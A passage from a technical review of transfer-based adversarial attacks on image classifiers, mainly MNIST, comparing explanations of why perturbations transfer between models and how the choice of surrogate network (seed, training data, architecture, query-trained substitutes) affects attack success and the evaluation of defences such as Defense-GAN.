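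These results cover only two digits and an ℓ2 limit, and they include no convolutional networks. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites evidence that Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, in which perturbations align with the models' weights, fails for models trained on ImageNet. Newer theory still relies on much the same factors. *DRIFT* (2025) gives an upper bound on transfer success that is proportional to ε and to the agreement between gradients, and proposes a defence that trains image filters so that their gradients disagree. *Information-Geometric Inverse Distillation for Enhancing Adversarial Transferability* (2025) replaces the single gradient with a set of directions to which a model's predicted probabilities are most sensitive. On average, a random direction from the surrogate's set strongly changes the target's predictions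 if the two models' sets overlap and the target is sensitive along the directions in its own set. A strong change may favor the correct class, so the theory adds a separate condition for crossing the decision boundary.

### Gradient angles between MNIST networks

Mądry and colleagues measured how closely loss gradients align between convolutional networks trained on all ten digits. They naturally trained the same architecture twice from different starting weights and computed the angle between the two networks' gradients at each of many test images. Gradients for the same image were somewhat correlated across the two networks. For comparison, gradients at random pairs of images within one network were uncorrelated.

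A weak correlation can be enough to fool the target, as the 78° angle in the worked example was. Two random directions in 784 dimensions nearly always lie within about 4° of perpendicular, so an angle of 78° would be unusual by chance.

Mądry and colleagues then repeated the experiment with networks trained on FGSM examples. The gradients were much less correlated, and the targets classified many more of the transferred images correctly. They also measured the loss along the line from the original digit to its adversarial version. The target's loss began to rise soon after the surrogate's in naturally trained pairs, but later and less steeply in FGSM-trained pairs.

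FGSM training may protect the target by making the two networks' gradients less similar, but other explanations are possible because both networks in the pair had the defence. The target may also have become less sensitive, which would lower S as well as R. The surrogate's gradients could also be misleading, because FGSM training is prone to gradient masking. An attack computed from masked gradients would be weak even if the two networks shared many adversarial examples. Separating these causes requires a defended target and an undefended surrogate.

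### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment of that kind while studying how much adversarial space two models share. They first counted perpendicular directions that each fool the surrogate on a given image.

Suppose a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε must raise the loss by γ to cause an error. Under the straight-line approximation, its direction must have a cosine of at least α = γ/(ε‖g‖₂) with the gradient. The squared cosines between g and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so the number of such directions, k, can't exceed 1/α². Tramèr and colleagues proved that an attacker can always reach this limit, rounded down, as long as it is no larger than the number of pixels:

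k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, 784).

If a step needs a cosine of only 0.2 with the gradient to cross the decision boundary, up to 25 mutually orthogonal directions work. The more a full gradient step overshoots the boundary, the more directions work.

"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" used perturbations of length up to 5, somewhat smaller than the usual MNIST budget. Moving all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a length of 8.4, or about 5.9 if clipping cancels half of the moves. Between two fully connected networks, an average of 44.28 directions fooled the surrogate, and 24.87 of these also fooled the target. The often repeated figure of a shared 25-dimensional space comes from this result. Random perturbations of length 5 from the space these directions span fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89%.

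The overlap was much smaller between two convolutional networks with different architectures, where only 2.24 of 15.18 directions (15%) transferred, compared with 56% for the fully connected pair. Random perturbations from the spanned space still fooled the convolutional target 63% of the time. Mixing several directions can bring a perturbation closer to the gradient than any single direction is, which may explain why the mixtures transferred better.

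"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" measured how far an image must move before each model changes its prediction, along adversarial directions, random directions and the line to the nearest test image of another class. In most cases, the boundaries of two models were closer to each other than to the image. For a pair of undefended fully connected networks, the surrogate's boundary in the adversarial direction was on average 1.64 from the image and 0.32 from the target's boundary, so an attack of length 5 goes well past both.

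Adversarially training the target while leaving the surrogate undefended raised the average difference to 0.63. On average, an image would then need to move about 2.27 to cross both boundaries, still less than half the distance the attack moves it. This defence had barely moved the boundary, so the target remained vulnerable to an attacker who had good gradients from another network. The result doesn't apply to Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network, whose accuracy stayed above 95% against examples from both surrogates they tried.

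An image just past the surrogate's boundary is less likely to fool another network, because a small difference between the two networks' boundaries can put it back on the correct side. One method in the paper searches only the region around each digit where the surrogate is exactly linear, and it tends to find smaller perturbations. It fooled the surrogate on 93% of images, but only 17% of its examples transferred, compared with 95% for the ℓ2 version of FGSM.

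Mądry and colleagues objected that this account applies mostly near the original image, where the loss is close to linear. They found successful perturbations whose dot product with the gradient was negative, which the linear approximation rules out. Successful perturbations also became less closely related to the initial gradient as the perturbation budget grew. The shared directions are therefore only part of the adversarial space at ε = 0.3.

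### An attack without a surrogate

Tramèr and colleagues looked to the data to explain why two networks have aligned gradients and nearby decision boundaries. They tested an attack that uses no network and instead moves each test digit a distance of 4 along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, toward the other class.

| Model | Accuracy on clean 3s and 7s | Accuracy after the shift |
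|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

On all ten digits, the perturbation was the sign of the difference between two class averages, with ε = 0.3. Accuracy fell to between 2% for the linear model and 66% for the convolutional network. An attacker can therefore make an undefended convolutional network misclassify about a third of MNIST digits using only the training images. Some of the apparent transfer between networks on MNIST may come from the shapes of the digits, so this attack would be a useful baseline for judging what a surrogate adds.

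Their theorem treats a classifier as a feature map φ followed by linear weights w. The shift must cause some misclassifications if w points roughly along the difference between the class averages in feature space, and φ turns the shift in pixels into a large enough shift along that difference. All the models except the convolutional network met these conditions. Accurate linear and quadratic classifiers of 3s and 7s must therefore share some adversarial examples.

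They also built a dataset on which transfer fails. They marked two central pixels in each image, giving them values with the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. A linear model can't use this mark, because neither pixel alone reveals the class. A quadratic model can multiply the two values and read the class from the sign of the product. Before the change, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two kinds of model. Afterward, both models were still easy to fool, but adversarial examples made on one didn't work on the other. A transfer attack between two accurate but fragile models can therefore fail to reveal either one's weakness if they rely on different patterns.

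### Shared non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made the patterns themselves the explanation. For a two-class problem with labels y = ±1, they define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. The feature is useful if it tends to point to the correct label:

E[y f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted change:

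E[min over permitted δ of y f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature helps a network classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its effect. In the worked example, the linear score favors the correct class by 2 before the white-box attack and the wrong class by 9.76 after it. Ordinary training reinforces any feature that predicts the label, so separate networks trained on similar data should learn many of the same non-robust features.

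To show that such features are real, Ilyas and colleagues changed training images slightly so that a naturally trained network assigned them to a chosen wrong class, then relabeled them with that class, so every label looked wrong to a person. In one version, each original class always received the same wrong label, so any visible features would mislead a new network. A network trained on these images still classified 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the correct class in unmodified images.

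Ilyas et al. trained five architectures on relabeled images made with a ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from these images. Shared features would produce this pattern, although five architectures is a small sample. In a related test by Nakkiran, perturbations designed not to transfer also failed to teach a new network anything useful. This supports the link between features and transfer, and shows that some adversarial examples don't depend on useful features.

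These experiments used CIFAR10 and a reduced ImageNet, where the perturbations were nearly invisible. MNIST perturbations at ε = 0.3 are easy to see, and some of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues shifted toward another class's average faintly show a second digit. The shared patterns on MNIST may therefore be easier for people to make sense of than the ones Ilyas and colleagues described.

### Superposition

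In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. Such a network stores features as overlapping directions, known as superposition, so activating one feature partly activates others. An attacker can make many small changes whose side effects add up to a wrong answer.

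They worked this out for a linear network that compresses an image into h = Wx and scores class j by w_j · h. The best ℓ2 perturbation for turning class j into class k is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_k − w_j).

If a second network stores the same features rotated by a matrix Q, its weights become QW and Qw_j. The best perturbation is then WᵀQᵀQ(w_k − w_j), which equals the original Wᵀ(w_k − w_j) because QᵀQ is the identity. Two networks can therefore share the same best attack even if their weights are entirely different.

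*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) argues that changes to the input transfer perfectly between two models that compute the same function, but changes to the internal values h don't, because a random rotation of h makes a change equally likely to help or hurt. The MNIST attacks in this literature change the input.

Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data where they controlled which features occurred together. When the features were independent, networks trained from different seeds arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Pairing the features raised the transfer rate to 33%, and linking all of them raised it to 98%. Each rate comes from 45 pairs of networks. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

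It is less clear how much this explains on MNIST. MNIST has only ten classes, and the network Mądry and colleagues used has a layer of 1,024 units, enough to keep the class directions apart. But a network may use far fewer dimensions than it has. In 384-dimensional image transformers trained on CIFAR10, stronger weight decay (a common form of regularization) reduced the number of dimensions effectively used from 29 to 6. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't the only cause.

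*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) applies the same mechanism to the relabeling experiment. If an attack works by combining useful features that interfere with each other, a network trained on attacked images could learn those features despite the wrong labels. On that reading, non-robust features are partly a property of how the network stores information, not only of the data.

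### What makes a good surrogate

The accounts overlap, but they lead to different advice.

| Account | What the networks share | Best surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear behavior | Weights close to those of a linear classifier | Any accurate, fairly linear model trained on similar data |
| Gradient alignment and variability | Gradient directions | A smooth, strongly regularized model |
| Shared subspaces | Adversarial directions and nearby boundaries | A model with boundaries close to the target's |
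| Non-robust features | Fragile but predictive patterns | A model that learns the same patterns as the target |
| Superposition | The arrangement of stored features | A model trained on data with the same correlations |

The sharpest disagreement is over whether the surrogate should be simple or similar to the target. Demontis and colleagues recommend a simple one, while the feature account implies that the surrogate should learn the same features as the target. A simple surrogate can fail, as it did on the marked 3s and 7s, where the linear surrogate couldn't represent the pattern that the quadratic target used. On ordinary MNIST, simple models capture much of what larger ones use, so a simple surrogate is a reasonable choice when the attacker knows nothing about the target. An evaluator who knows the target's architecture and training method has less reason to use one.

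Studies also conflict on regularization. Demontis and colleagues found that it made targets harder to attack, while Stevinson and colleagues warn that it can increase interference between features and so create vulnerabilities. Stevinson and colleagues found that weight decay made attacks follow the predicted pattern of interference more closely, but this doesn't show that more attacks succeeded. For small MNIST models, the direct measurements by Demontis and colleagues are the better guide.

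The feature account also implies that the best surrogate depends on the target's defence. Adversarial training discourages a network from using non-robust features, so examples from a naturally trained surrogate should transfer poorly to a defended target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of 36 architectures that included defended targets, reports that examples from adversarially trained surrogates transferred significantly better than those from naturally trained ones. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that defended classifiers were sensitive in similar parts of the image, while naturally trained classifiers had almost nothing in common with each other or with the defended ones. This last result is hard to reconcile with the 25 shared directions on MNIST. How much naturally trained networks share probably depends on the dataset and the architectures,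 as the drop to about two directions between convolutional networks suggests.

An attacker can also use several surrogates. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) bounds the attack's performance on the target by its performance on the surrogates plus a gap that depends on how much surrogates and targets differ. The paper recommends a varied set of surrogates and perturbations that lie in flat regions of their loss. Variety should help, because a direction that works on several different models is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested attacks based on each of the main theories and found mixed evidence on flatness.

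These accounts all concern average transfer rates. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a study by Katzir and Elovici that found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular example would fool an unseen target. An attacker who gets only one attempt may therefore gain little from knowing that a surrogate's examples transfer well on average.

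## Same architecture, different training run: random seeds and training data

An attacker who doesn't know r, the randomness of the target's training run, can get closest to the target by training a surrogate with the same architecture, images and labels. The two training runs then differ only in r.

### What a new seed changes

A random seed is the number that starts a random number generator. In training, it typically determines the initial weights, the order of the training images and the dropout masks, which switch off randomly chosen units at each step so that the network can't depend on any one of them.

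Accuracy on clean digits hardly depends on the seed. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout design five times with FGSM adversarial training, changing only the seeds. Four runs had a test error of 0.77% and the fifth had 0.83%, a difference of six digits in 10,000. But networks with nearly equal clean accuracy may respond differently to an attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks from different seeds and tested whether averaging them in an ensemble would cancel out each network's quirks. At ε = 0.25, the ensemble's error rate was 91.1% on FGSM examples computed on the whole ensemble and still 87.9% on examples computed on only one member.

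One member contributes only a twelfth of the average, so most of that error must come from the other eleven networks, whose seeds the attack did not use. For comparison, a single maxout network misclassified 89.4% of its own FGSM examples. For undefended networks like these, the attacker loses very little by not knowing the seed.

The 87.9% slightly overstates transfer because the attacked network was part of the ensemble. It is also a single result, so it doesn't show how much the error rate would vary if the attacker picked a different member. Roughly nine in ten digits were misclassified either way, so the scores had little room to differ.

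### Retrained copies of defended networks

The seed matters more when the target has a defence. The table shows how much accuracy networks trained by Mądry and colleagues lost to PGD examples made on the target itself and to those made on a retrained copy. The last column, calculated from their results, divides the second loss by the first. The MNIST attacks took 40 steps at ε = 0.3, and the CIFAR10 attacks took seven steps at ε = 8/255.

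| Target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on its own examples | Accuracy on the copy's examples | Share of the loss that transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD-trained | 98.8% | 93.2% | 96.0% | 50% |
| CIFAR10, small, PGD-trained | 79.4% | 47.1% | 57.7% | 67% |
| CIFAR10, wide, PGD-trained | 87.3% | 50.0% | 64.2% | 62% |
| CIFAR10, small, naturally trained | 92.7% | 1.2% | 6.6% | 94% |
| CIFAR10, wide, naturally trained | 95.2% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 105% |

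Nearly all of the loss transferred between naturally trained copies, but only half to two-thirds did between PGD-trained copies. In the last row, examples made on the copy did more damage than those made on the target itself, so the seven-step white-box attack had not found the worst permitted images.

PGD training may remove weaknesses that all training runs share and leave ones more specific to each run. But the defended pairs differ from the undefended ones in both surrogate and target, so these results can't show which of the two is responsible.

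Mądry and colleagues also tested a larger network. When they doubled the number of filters in both convolutional layers of their naturally trained MNIST network and trained two copies of the larger version, the target classified slightly more of the transferred images correctly. For their main MNIST target, FGSM examples from architecture B lowered accuracy slightly more than any examples from the retrained copy, although they had studied retrained copies because they expected them to be the most dangerous surrogates.

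### Seed variation and sampling error

A score from one retrained copy is only one sample of the scores that retrained copies could give. Madry's group published two such scores for PGD-trained MNIST networks attacked with PGD: 96.0%, shown in the table, and 97.79%, from the group's public contest (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017).

The 1.8-point gap is well beyond the sampling error of about ±0.4 points on 10,000 digits, and both attacks used the same digits anyway.

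The surrogate's seed probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the contest's target seems to have been a different network and was harder to fool in general. Its accuracy under white-box FGSM was 96.36%, compared with 95.6% for the paper's target. Under white-box PGD with 100 steps and one start, the contest's target scored 92.52% and the paper's 91.8%. On FGSM examples from a retrained copy, the scores were 97.66% and 96.8%.

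In these three comparisons, where the attacks match, the scores differ by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which leaves about one point of the PGD gap unexplained. Either the surrogate's seed or the PGD settings could explain it. The paper's attack used 40 steps, but the contest's leaderboard doesn't list the number of steps for its transfer attack. Extra steps probably made little difference, since going from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts changed the paper's transfer score by only 0.3 points. The published results use only one surrogate per target, so they can't separate the effect of the seed from that of the PGD settings.

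Testing on more digits would reduce sampling error but not the variation between seeds. If the scores from different surrogate seeds had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a score from one surrogate would usually fall within about one point of the average, a margin more than twice the sampling error. Averaging over ten surrogates would reduce that margin to about 0.3 points.

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) varies the surrogate's seed and the target's seed separately. It used 102 VGG-19 networks trained on CIFAR10 that differed only in their random initial weights, with two as surrogates and the other 100 as targets. The study ran identical attacks on both surrogates to produce matching sets of examples, then measured how often matching examples had the same outcome. The 100 targets are enough to show how results vary with the target's seed, but two surrogates are a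 small sample of surrogate seeds.

Training a small network on MNIST takes little compute, so an evaluator could train ten targets and ten surrogates and attack every target from every surrogate. Averaging each target's results over the surrogates would show which targets are more robust, and averaging each surrogate's results over the targets would show which surrogates are stronger. A paper that trains one target and one surrogate reports only one of these 100 results.

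The lowest score is a more useful measure of robustness than the average, because every score is an upper bound on robust accuracy. The evaluator can tighten the bound by counting a digit as correct only if the target correctly classifies every surrogate's version of it. An attacker who can't query the target can't choose the best version for each digit, so this score measures the target's weakness better than it measures a real attacker's success.

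### Combining several training runs

An attacker who doesn't know the target's seed can look for images that work across many seeds. In symbols, the attacker trains K surrogates h′₁, …, h′_K and looks for the permitted image x′ that maximizes

(1/K) Σₖ L(h′ₖ(x′), y).

A simple model shows why this should help. Suppose each network's gradient is the sum of a part c that all training runs share and a part that is specific to its seed. Suppose also that the specific parts all have the same length and are perpendicular to c and to each other. If the cosine between any two networks' gradients is ρ, the cosine between the target's gradient and the average of K surrogates' gradients is

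ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

| Number of surrogates, K | Cosine when ρ = 0.2 | Cosine when ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| No limit | 0.45 | 0.89 |

Averaging the surrogates' gradients cancels the parts specific to each seed, but the target's gradient keeps its own seed-specific part, so the cosine between the average and the target's gradient never reaches 1. Under an ℓ2 limit and the straight-line approximation, the rise in the target's loss is proportional to this cosine. Compared with one surrogate, twelve would nearly double the attack's effect when ρ = 0.2 but add only about a tenth when ρ = 0.8, so extra training runs should help most where retrained copies have quite different gradients.

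Training twelve networks takes twelve times as much computation as training one. *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to get varied weights with less computation. The method treats the target's weights as unknown and draws approximate samples from their posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible set of weights given the training data. It then attacks the sampled networks together.

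On ImageNet, this surrogate reached a success rate of 94% and took 2.4 exaflops (billions of billions of operations) to train, compared with 11.6 for an ensemble of independently trained networks. Across ImageNet, CIFAR10 and MNIST, it raised the success rates of four attacks by up to 83.2 percentage points, though this maximum doesn't indicate the typical gain on MNIST. Gubri and colleagues also compared the surrogate alone with three methods that try to improve transfer while making the adversarial examples, and it transferred better in 87.5% of the comparisons.

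Large Geometric Vicinity, a later method by Gubri's group, starts from one normally trained network. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes how the attacker continues training it at a high, constant learning rate and saves the weights along the way. The large updates keep changing the weights, so one extended run produces many different surrogates.

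Even within a single training run, the attacker can choose when to stop. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found that attacks made with CIFAR10 surrogates from earlier in training transferred much better than attacks made with the versions that had the best loss. If the same holds on MNIST, a copy trained for as long as the target may not be the strongest surrogate, even though it matches the target most closely.

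### Disjoint training images

An attacker may also lack the target's training images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested this case by splitting the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two fully connected networks on the first half, one with hidden layers of 100 and 100 units and the other with 123 and 456. They trained a third network, also with 100 and 100 units, on the second half. All three had clean test errors of about 2%.

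Instead of FGSM or PGD, they searched for the smallest change that would make each network misclassify each test digit. They measured a change by its root mean square over the 784 pixels,

d = √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / 784).

The smallest successful changes averaged about 0.06. Szegedy and colleagues then lengthened each change to d = 0.1, keeping its direction, and tested the networks again. Each cell of the table gives two error rates for the target, one for each choice of which network is the surrogate.

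| What differs between the two networks | Smallest changes | Changes lengthened to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 5.9% and 8.2% | 43% and 27% |
| Layer sizes | 26.2% and 6.25% | 98% and 96% |
| Both | 5.1% and 8.2% | 22% and 50% |

The smallest changes transferred poorly, since each one stops as soon as it crosses the surrogate's decision boundary. They still caused more errors than random noise of about the same size, which gave error rates between 2.2% and 2.6%. At d = 0.1, noise caused errors on less than 3% of digits, while the lengthened adversarial changes caused errors on 22% to 98%.

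In this experiment, changing the training images reduced transfer far more than changing the layer sizes. Some of the reduction in the first row could come from the seed, because there was no control in which two identical networks trained on the same images from different seeds. But the networks in the second row also started from different weights, since their layer sizes differed, and at least 96% of the lengthened examples still fooled the other network. Most of the drop to 43% and 27% therefore probably comes from the training images.

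Exchanging the surrogate and target changed the error rate by 16 points, with 43% in one direction and 27% in the other. Both networks had the same architecture and number of training images, and the attack was the same in each direction. Researchers who tested only one direction could have reported either figure as the effect of disjoint data.

These changes were much smaller than the usual MNIST budget allows. At d = 0.1, a change has an ℓ2 length of 2.8, while an FGSM change at ε = 0.3 can reach 8.4. Larger changes should go further past both networks' decision boundaries, so the choice of training images may matter less at ε = 0.3. Demontis and colleagues, who also trained surrogates and targets on separate images, found that simple surrogates worked well with only a fifth of the attacker's data.

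Szegedy and colleagues also varied the strength of weight decay in a linear softmax classifier. Adversarial examples made on a model with a decay setting of 10⁻² gave a model with 10⁻⁴ an error rate of 87.1%. Examples made on the 10⁻⁴ model gave the 10⁻² model an error rate of 11.7%, barely above its 10% error rate on unmodified images. Random seeds can't explain this difference, because the training problem has a single best solution and they trained each model until it converged.

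Much of this asymmetry comes from the size of the changes. Fooling the more strongly regularized model took an average change of 0.1, compared with 0.062 for the other. The larger changes would have helped adversarial examples made on that model transfer. A fixed budget such as ε = 0.3 avoids this problem by giving every surrogate the same limit.

### Surrogates trained on the target's answers

An attacker who can query the target needs very few labeled images. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) assumed that the attacker sees only the target's predicted labels and knows nothing about its architecture, weights or training data. They trained a surrogate (which they call a substitute) on images that the target had labeled.

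1. Collect a small starting set S₀, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Send the images to the target and record the label ỹ that it gives each one.
4. Train the surrogate from scratch on the labeled images.
5. Use the surrogate to create new images near the existing ones, then return to step 3.

The fifth step is called Jacobian-based augmentation. The Jacobian J(x) is a table of derivatives that gives the rate at which each of the surrogate's ten outputs changes as each pixel gets brighter. The attacker takes the row for the label ỹ, keeps only the signs and moves every pixel by a small amount λ:

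Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ ∪ {x + λ sign(J(x)[ỹ]) : x in Sₜ}.

The step resembles FGSM but is used to collect training data. It moves each image in the direction to which the surrogate's output for that label is most sensitive, and the target's output for the new image shows whether the surrogate is correct at that point. Surrogates trained on images of random noise instead failed to learn the task.

Each round doubles the set, so n starting images require n·2ᵗ labels after t rounds. A hundred images become 6,400 after six rounds, far fewer than the 60,000 in the MNIST training set. The attacker has to supply only the first hundred.

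Papernot and colleagues tried the attack on a classifier that the company MetaMind had trained automatically on 50,000 MNIST images they uploaded. They could not see its architecture or weights. Its accuracy was 94.97%, which is low for MNIST. They started one surrogate from 150 MNIST test digits and another from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. After six rounds with λ = 0.1, they made FGSM examples at ε = 0.3.

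| Starting images | Surrogate's accuracy on clean digits | Target's error on the surrogate's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST test digits | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| 100 hand-drawn digits | 67.00% | 78.72% |

The second surrogate misclassified a third of clean digits, yet its adversarial examples were almost as damaging as the first one's. A surrogate can evidently be a poor digit classifier and still have useful gradients. The small gap also suggests that attackers don't need images from the target's own dataset, at least when the target labels the images they use instead.

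The 84.24% figure depends heavily on the perturbation budget ε and the target. Against a convolutional network that Papernot and colleagues trained themselves, a surrogate's examples caused errors on only 22.35% of digits at ε = 0.25 but on 85.22% at ε = 0.5, a budget large enough to turn every digit gray. Raising λ, a setting used only to train the surrogate, from 0.1 to 0.3 cut the measured error at ε = 0.25 by about half, to 10.82%.

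Two refinements reduced the number of queries. Reversing the sign of λ every few rounds kept the new images from drifting outside the range of valid pixel values. Reservoir sampling picks a fixed number κ of images to augment in each round after round s, so the number of queries no longer doubles. The total falls from n·2ᵗ to

n·2ˢ + κ(t − s).

With n = 100, t = 10, s = 3 and κ = 400, this takes 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) used the same sampling method to train neural network and logistic regression surrogates.

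Papernot and colleagues used both kinds of surrogate to attack MNIST classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, each about 92% accurate. The table gives the targets' error rates on FGSM examples at ε = 0.3. Only the 2,000-query surrogates used the two refinements.

| Queries | Amazon, neural network surrogate | Amazon, logistic regression surrogate | Google, neural network surrogate | Google, logistic regression surrogate |
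|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

According to Amazon's documentation, its classifier was a logistic regression model, which may explain why the matching surrogate needed only 800 queries. Among the surrogates trained without the refinements, more queries always helped. The refinements raised the logistic regression surrogate's result against Google from 92.05% to 97.72% with less than a third of the queries. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell how much of a difference like this is due to the refinements rather than chance.

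To see why these surrogates worked, Papernot and colleagues compared the signs of the surrogate's gradient with those of the target's on the 10,000 test digits. For each pixel, they counted how often both gradients were positive and compared the count with the number expected if the two were independent. The chi-squared statistic, which adds up the squared discrepancies, was 596 for random signs and between 61,403 and 88,813 for nine surrogates of different architectures. Agreement was highest near the center of the image, where the strokes are, and increased during training.

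The test gives strong evidence that the gradients are related, but a higher statistic didn't mean a better surrogate. The surrogate with the lowest statistic fooled the target on 75.74% of digits at ε = 0.4, while the surrogate with the highest fooled it on 61.17%. The statistic also rises when signs disagree more often than chance predicts, which wouldn't help an attacker.

### Defense-GAN and the cost of a weak surrogate

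Researchers soon adopted these surrogates to test defences. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, proposed cleaning each image before classifying it. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator turns a short list of random numbers into a realistic digit. The defence searches for the generated digit closest to each incoming image and passes that digit to the classifier. The generator has only learned to draw ordinary digits, so the replacement should leave out most of the attacker's changes.

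For the black-box test, Samangouei and colleagues set aside 150 test digits to start the surrogate's training and used the target's labels for the synthetic images. They then made FGSM examples at ε = 0.3 from the remaining 9,850 test digits. They tested four classifiers, A to D, against surrogates with architectures B and E. Their architecture B is different from the one Mądry and colleagues call B. The table gives each classifier's black-box and white-box accuracy.

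| Classifier | White-box, no defence | From surrogate B, no defence | From surrogate E, no defence | From surrogate B, with Defense-GAN | From surrogate E, with Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21.7% | 63.4% | 54.3% | 93.1% | 91.4% |
| B | 2.2% | 28.2% | 21.3% | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| C | 33.1% | 66.5% | 80.5% | 93.6% | 92.2% |
| D | 3.8% | 46.4% | 39.3% | 92.7% | 91.6% |

Without a defence, every classifier scored 19 to 47 points higher under the transfer attack than under white-box FGSM, which shows how weak the surrogates were. Classifier C would look fairly robust with 80.5% accuracy under the transfer attack, but white-box FGSM reduced it to 33.1%. Matching the surrogate's architecture to the classifier's wasn't enough to fix this, since classifier B kept 28.2% accuracy against a matching surrogate.

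This makes the Defense-GAN scores hard to interpret. The defence blocked most of the examples that had fooled the undefended classifiers, but an attack that misses so many errors on an undefended network could miss many on a defended one too. Samangouei and colleagues reported accuracies of 95.6% to 98.9% for the defended classifiers under white-box FGSM. These are higher than the transfer scores, a sign that the white-box attack was not working properly.

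The choice of surrogate changed some results even more. Samangouei and colleagues also tested classifier A after adversarial training with FGSM at ε = 0.15. Its accuracy was 62.2% against attacks made with surrogate B and 93.3% against those made with surrogate E. The surrogates differed in both architecture and training run, so without repeated runs of each, we can't tell which difference explains the 31-point gap.

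Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, measured the effect of surrogate quality more directly. They trained two surrogates on the scores that an undefended MNIST target gave to copies of 100 test digits, adding random noise to the copies for only one of the surrogates. The average ℓ2 change needed to fool the target was 1.57 using the surrogate trained with noise and 3.10 using the one trained without it, compared with 1.25 for a white-box attack. Anyone who relied on the surrogate trained without noise would have overestimated the change the target could withstand by a factor of about two and a half.

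They also repeated Papernot and colleagues' attack against Defense-GAN with an added detector, which rejects an image if it differs too much from the closest generated digit. At ε = 0.3, only 7% of the examples fooled the classifier and evaded the detector. At ε = 0.5, 92 of 100 examples fooled the classifier, but the detector caught them all. A stronger attack by Hashemi and colleagues fooled the classifier and evaded the detector on all 100 digits. That attack didn't limit the change to each pixel and checked each image against the target while making it, so its success rate isn't directly comparable with the 7%. But it does show that the low rate came from the first attack and its constraints rather than a lack of adversarial examples.

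Differences between surrogates also complicate comparisons between defences. *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (Alirezaei and Tasdizen, 2022) compares its own classifier with Defense-GAN under the same kind of black-box attack. The classifier scored 96.1% against surrogate B and 95.6% against surrogate E, compared with the 93.1% and 91.4% that Samangouei and colleagues had published for Defense-GAN. The surrogates used against the new classifier had the same architectures as those used against Defense-GAN, but they started from 160 digits instead of 150 and learned from a different target's labels. The lead of three to four points is well beyond sampling error, but it could reflect differences between the surrogates as well as between the defences. Attacking each defence from several newly trained surrogates would show how much of the lead remains.

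## Surrogates with a different architecture

An attacker who has the target's training images may still not know its architecture, and on MNIST a wrong guess can greatly change how often the attack succeeds. One undefended convolutional network misclassified 45.7% of the FGSM examples made with one surrogate and 85.9% of those made with another, although both surrogates were trained on the same digits.

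### Linear models, sigmoid networks and an autoencoder

Szegedy and colleagues compared six MNIST models. Three were linear softmax classifiers with weight decay λ set to 10⁻⁴, 10⁻² and 1. Two were fully connected networks with two hidden layers of sigmoid units, whose outputs rise smoothly from 0 to 1. The sixth was a softmax classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Test error was 7.4% to 20% for the linear models and below 2% for the other three.

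For each model, they searched for the smallest change that would make it misclassify each training digit, then tested the other five models on the changed digits. The table shows the targets' error rates. The size of a change, d, is again its root mean square over the 784 pixels.

| Surrogate | Average d | Linear, λ = 10⁻⁴ | Linear, λ = 10⁻² | Linear, λ = 1 | Sigmoid, 100-100 | Sigmoid, 200-200 | Autoencoder |
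|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 10⁻⁴ | 0.062 | – | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
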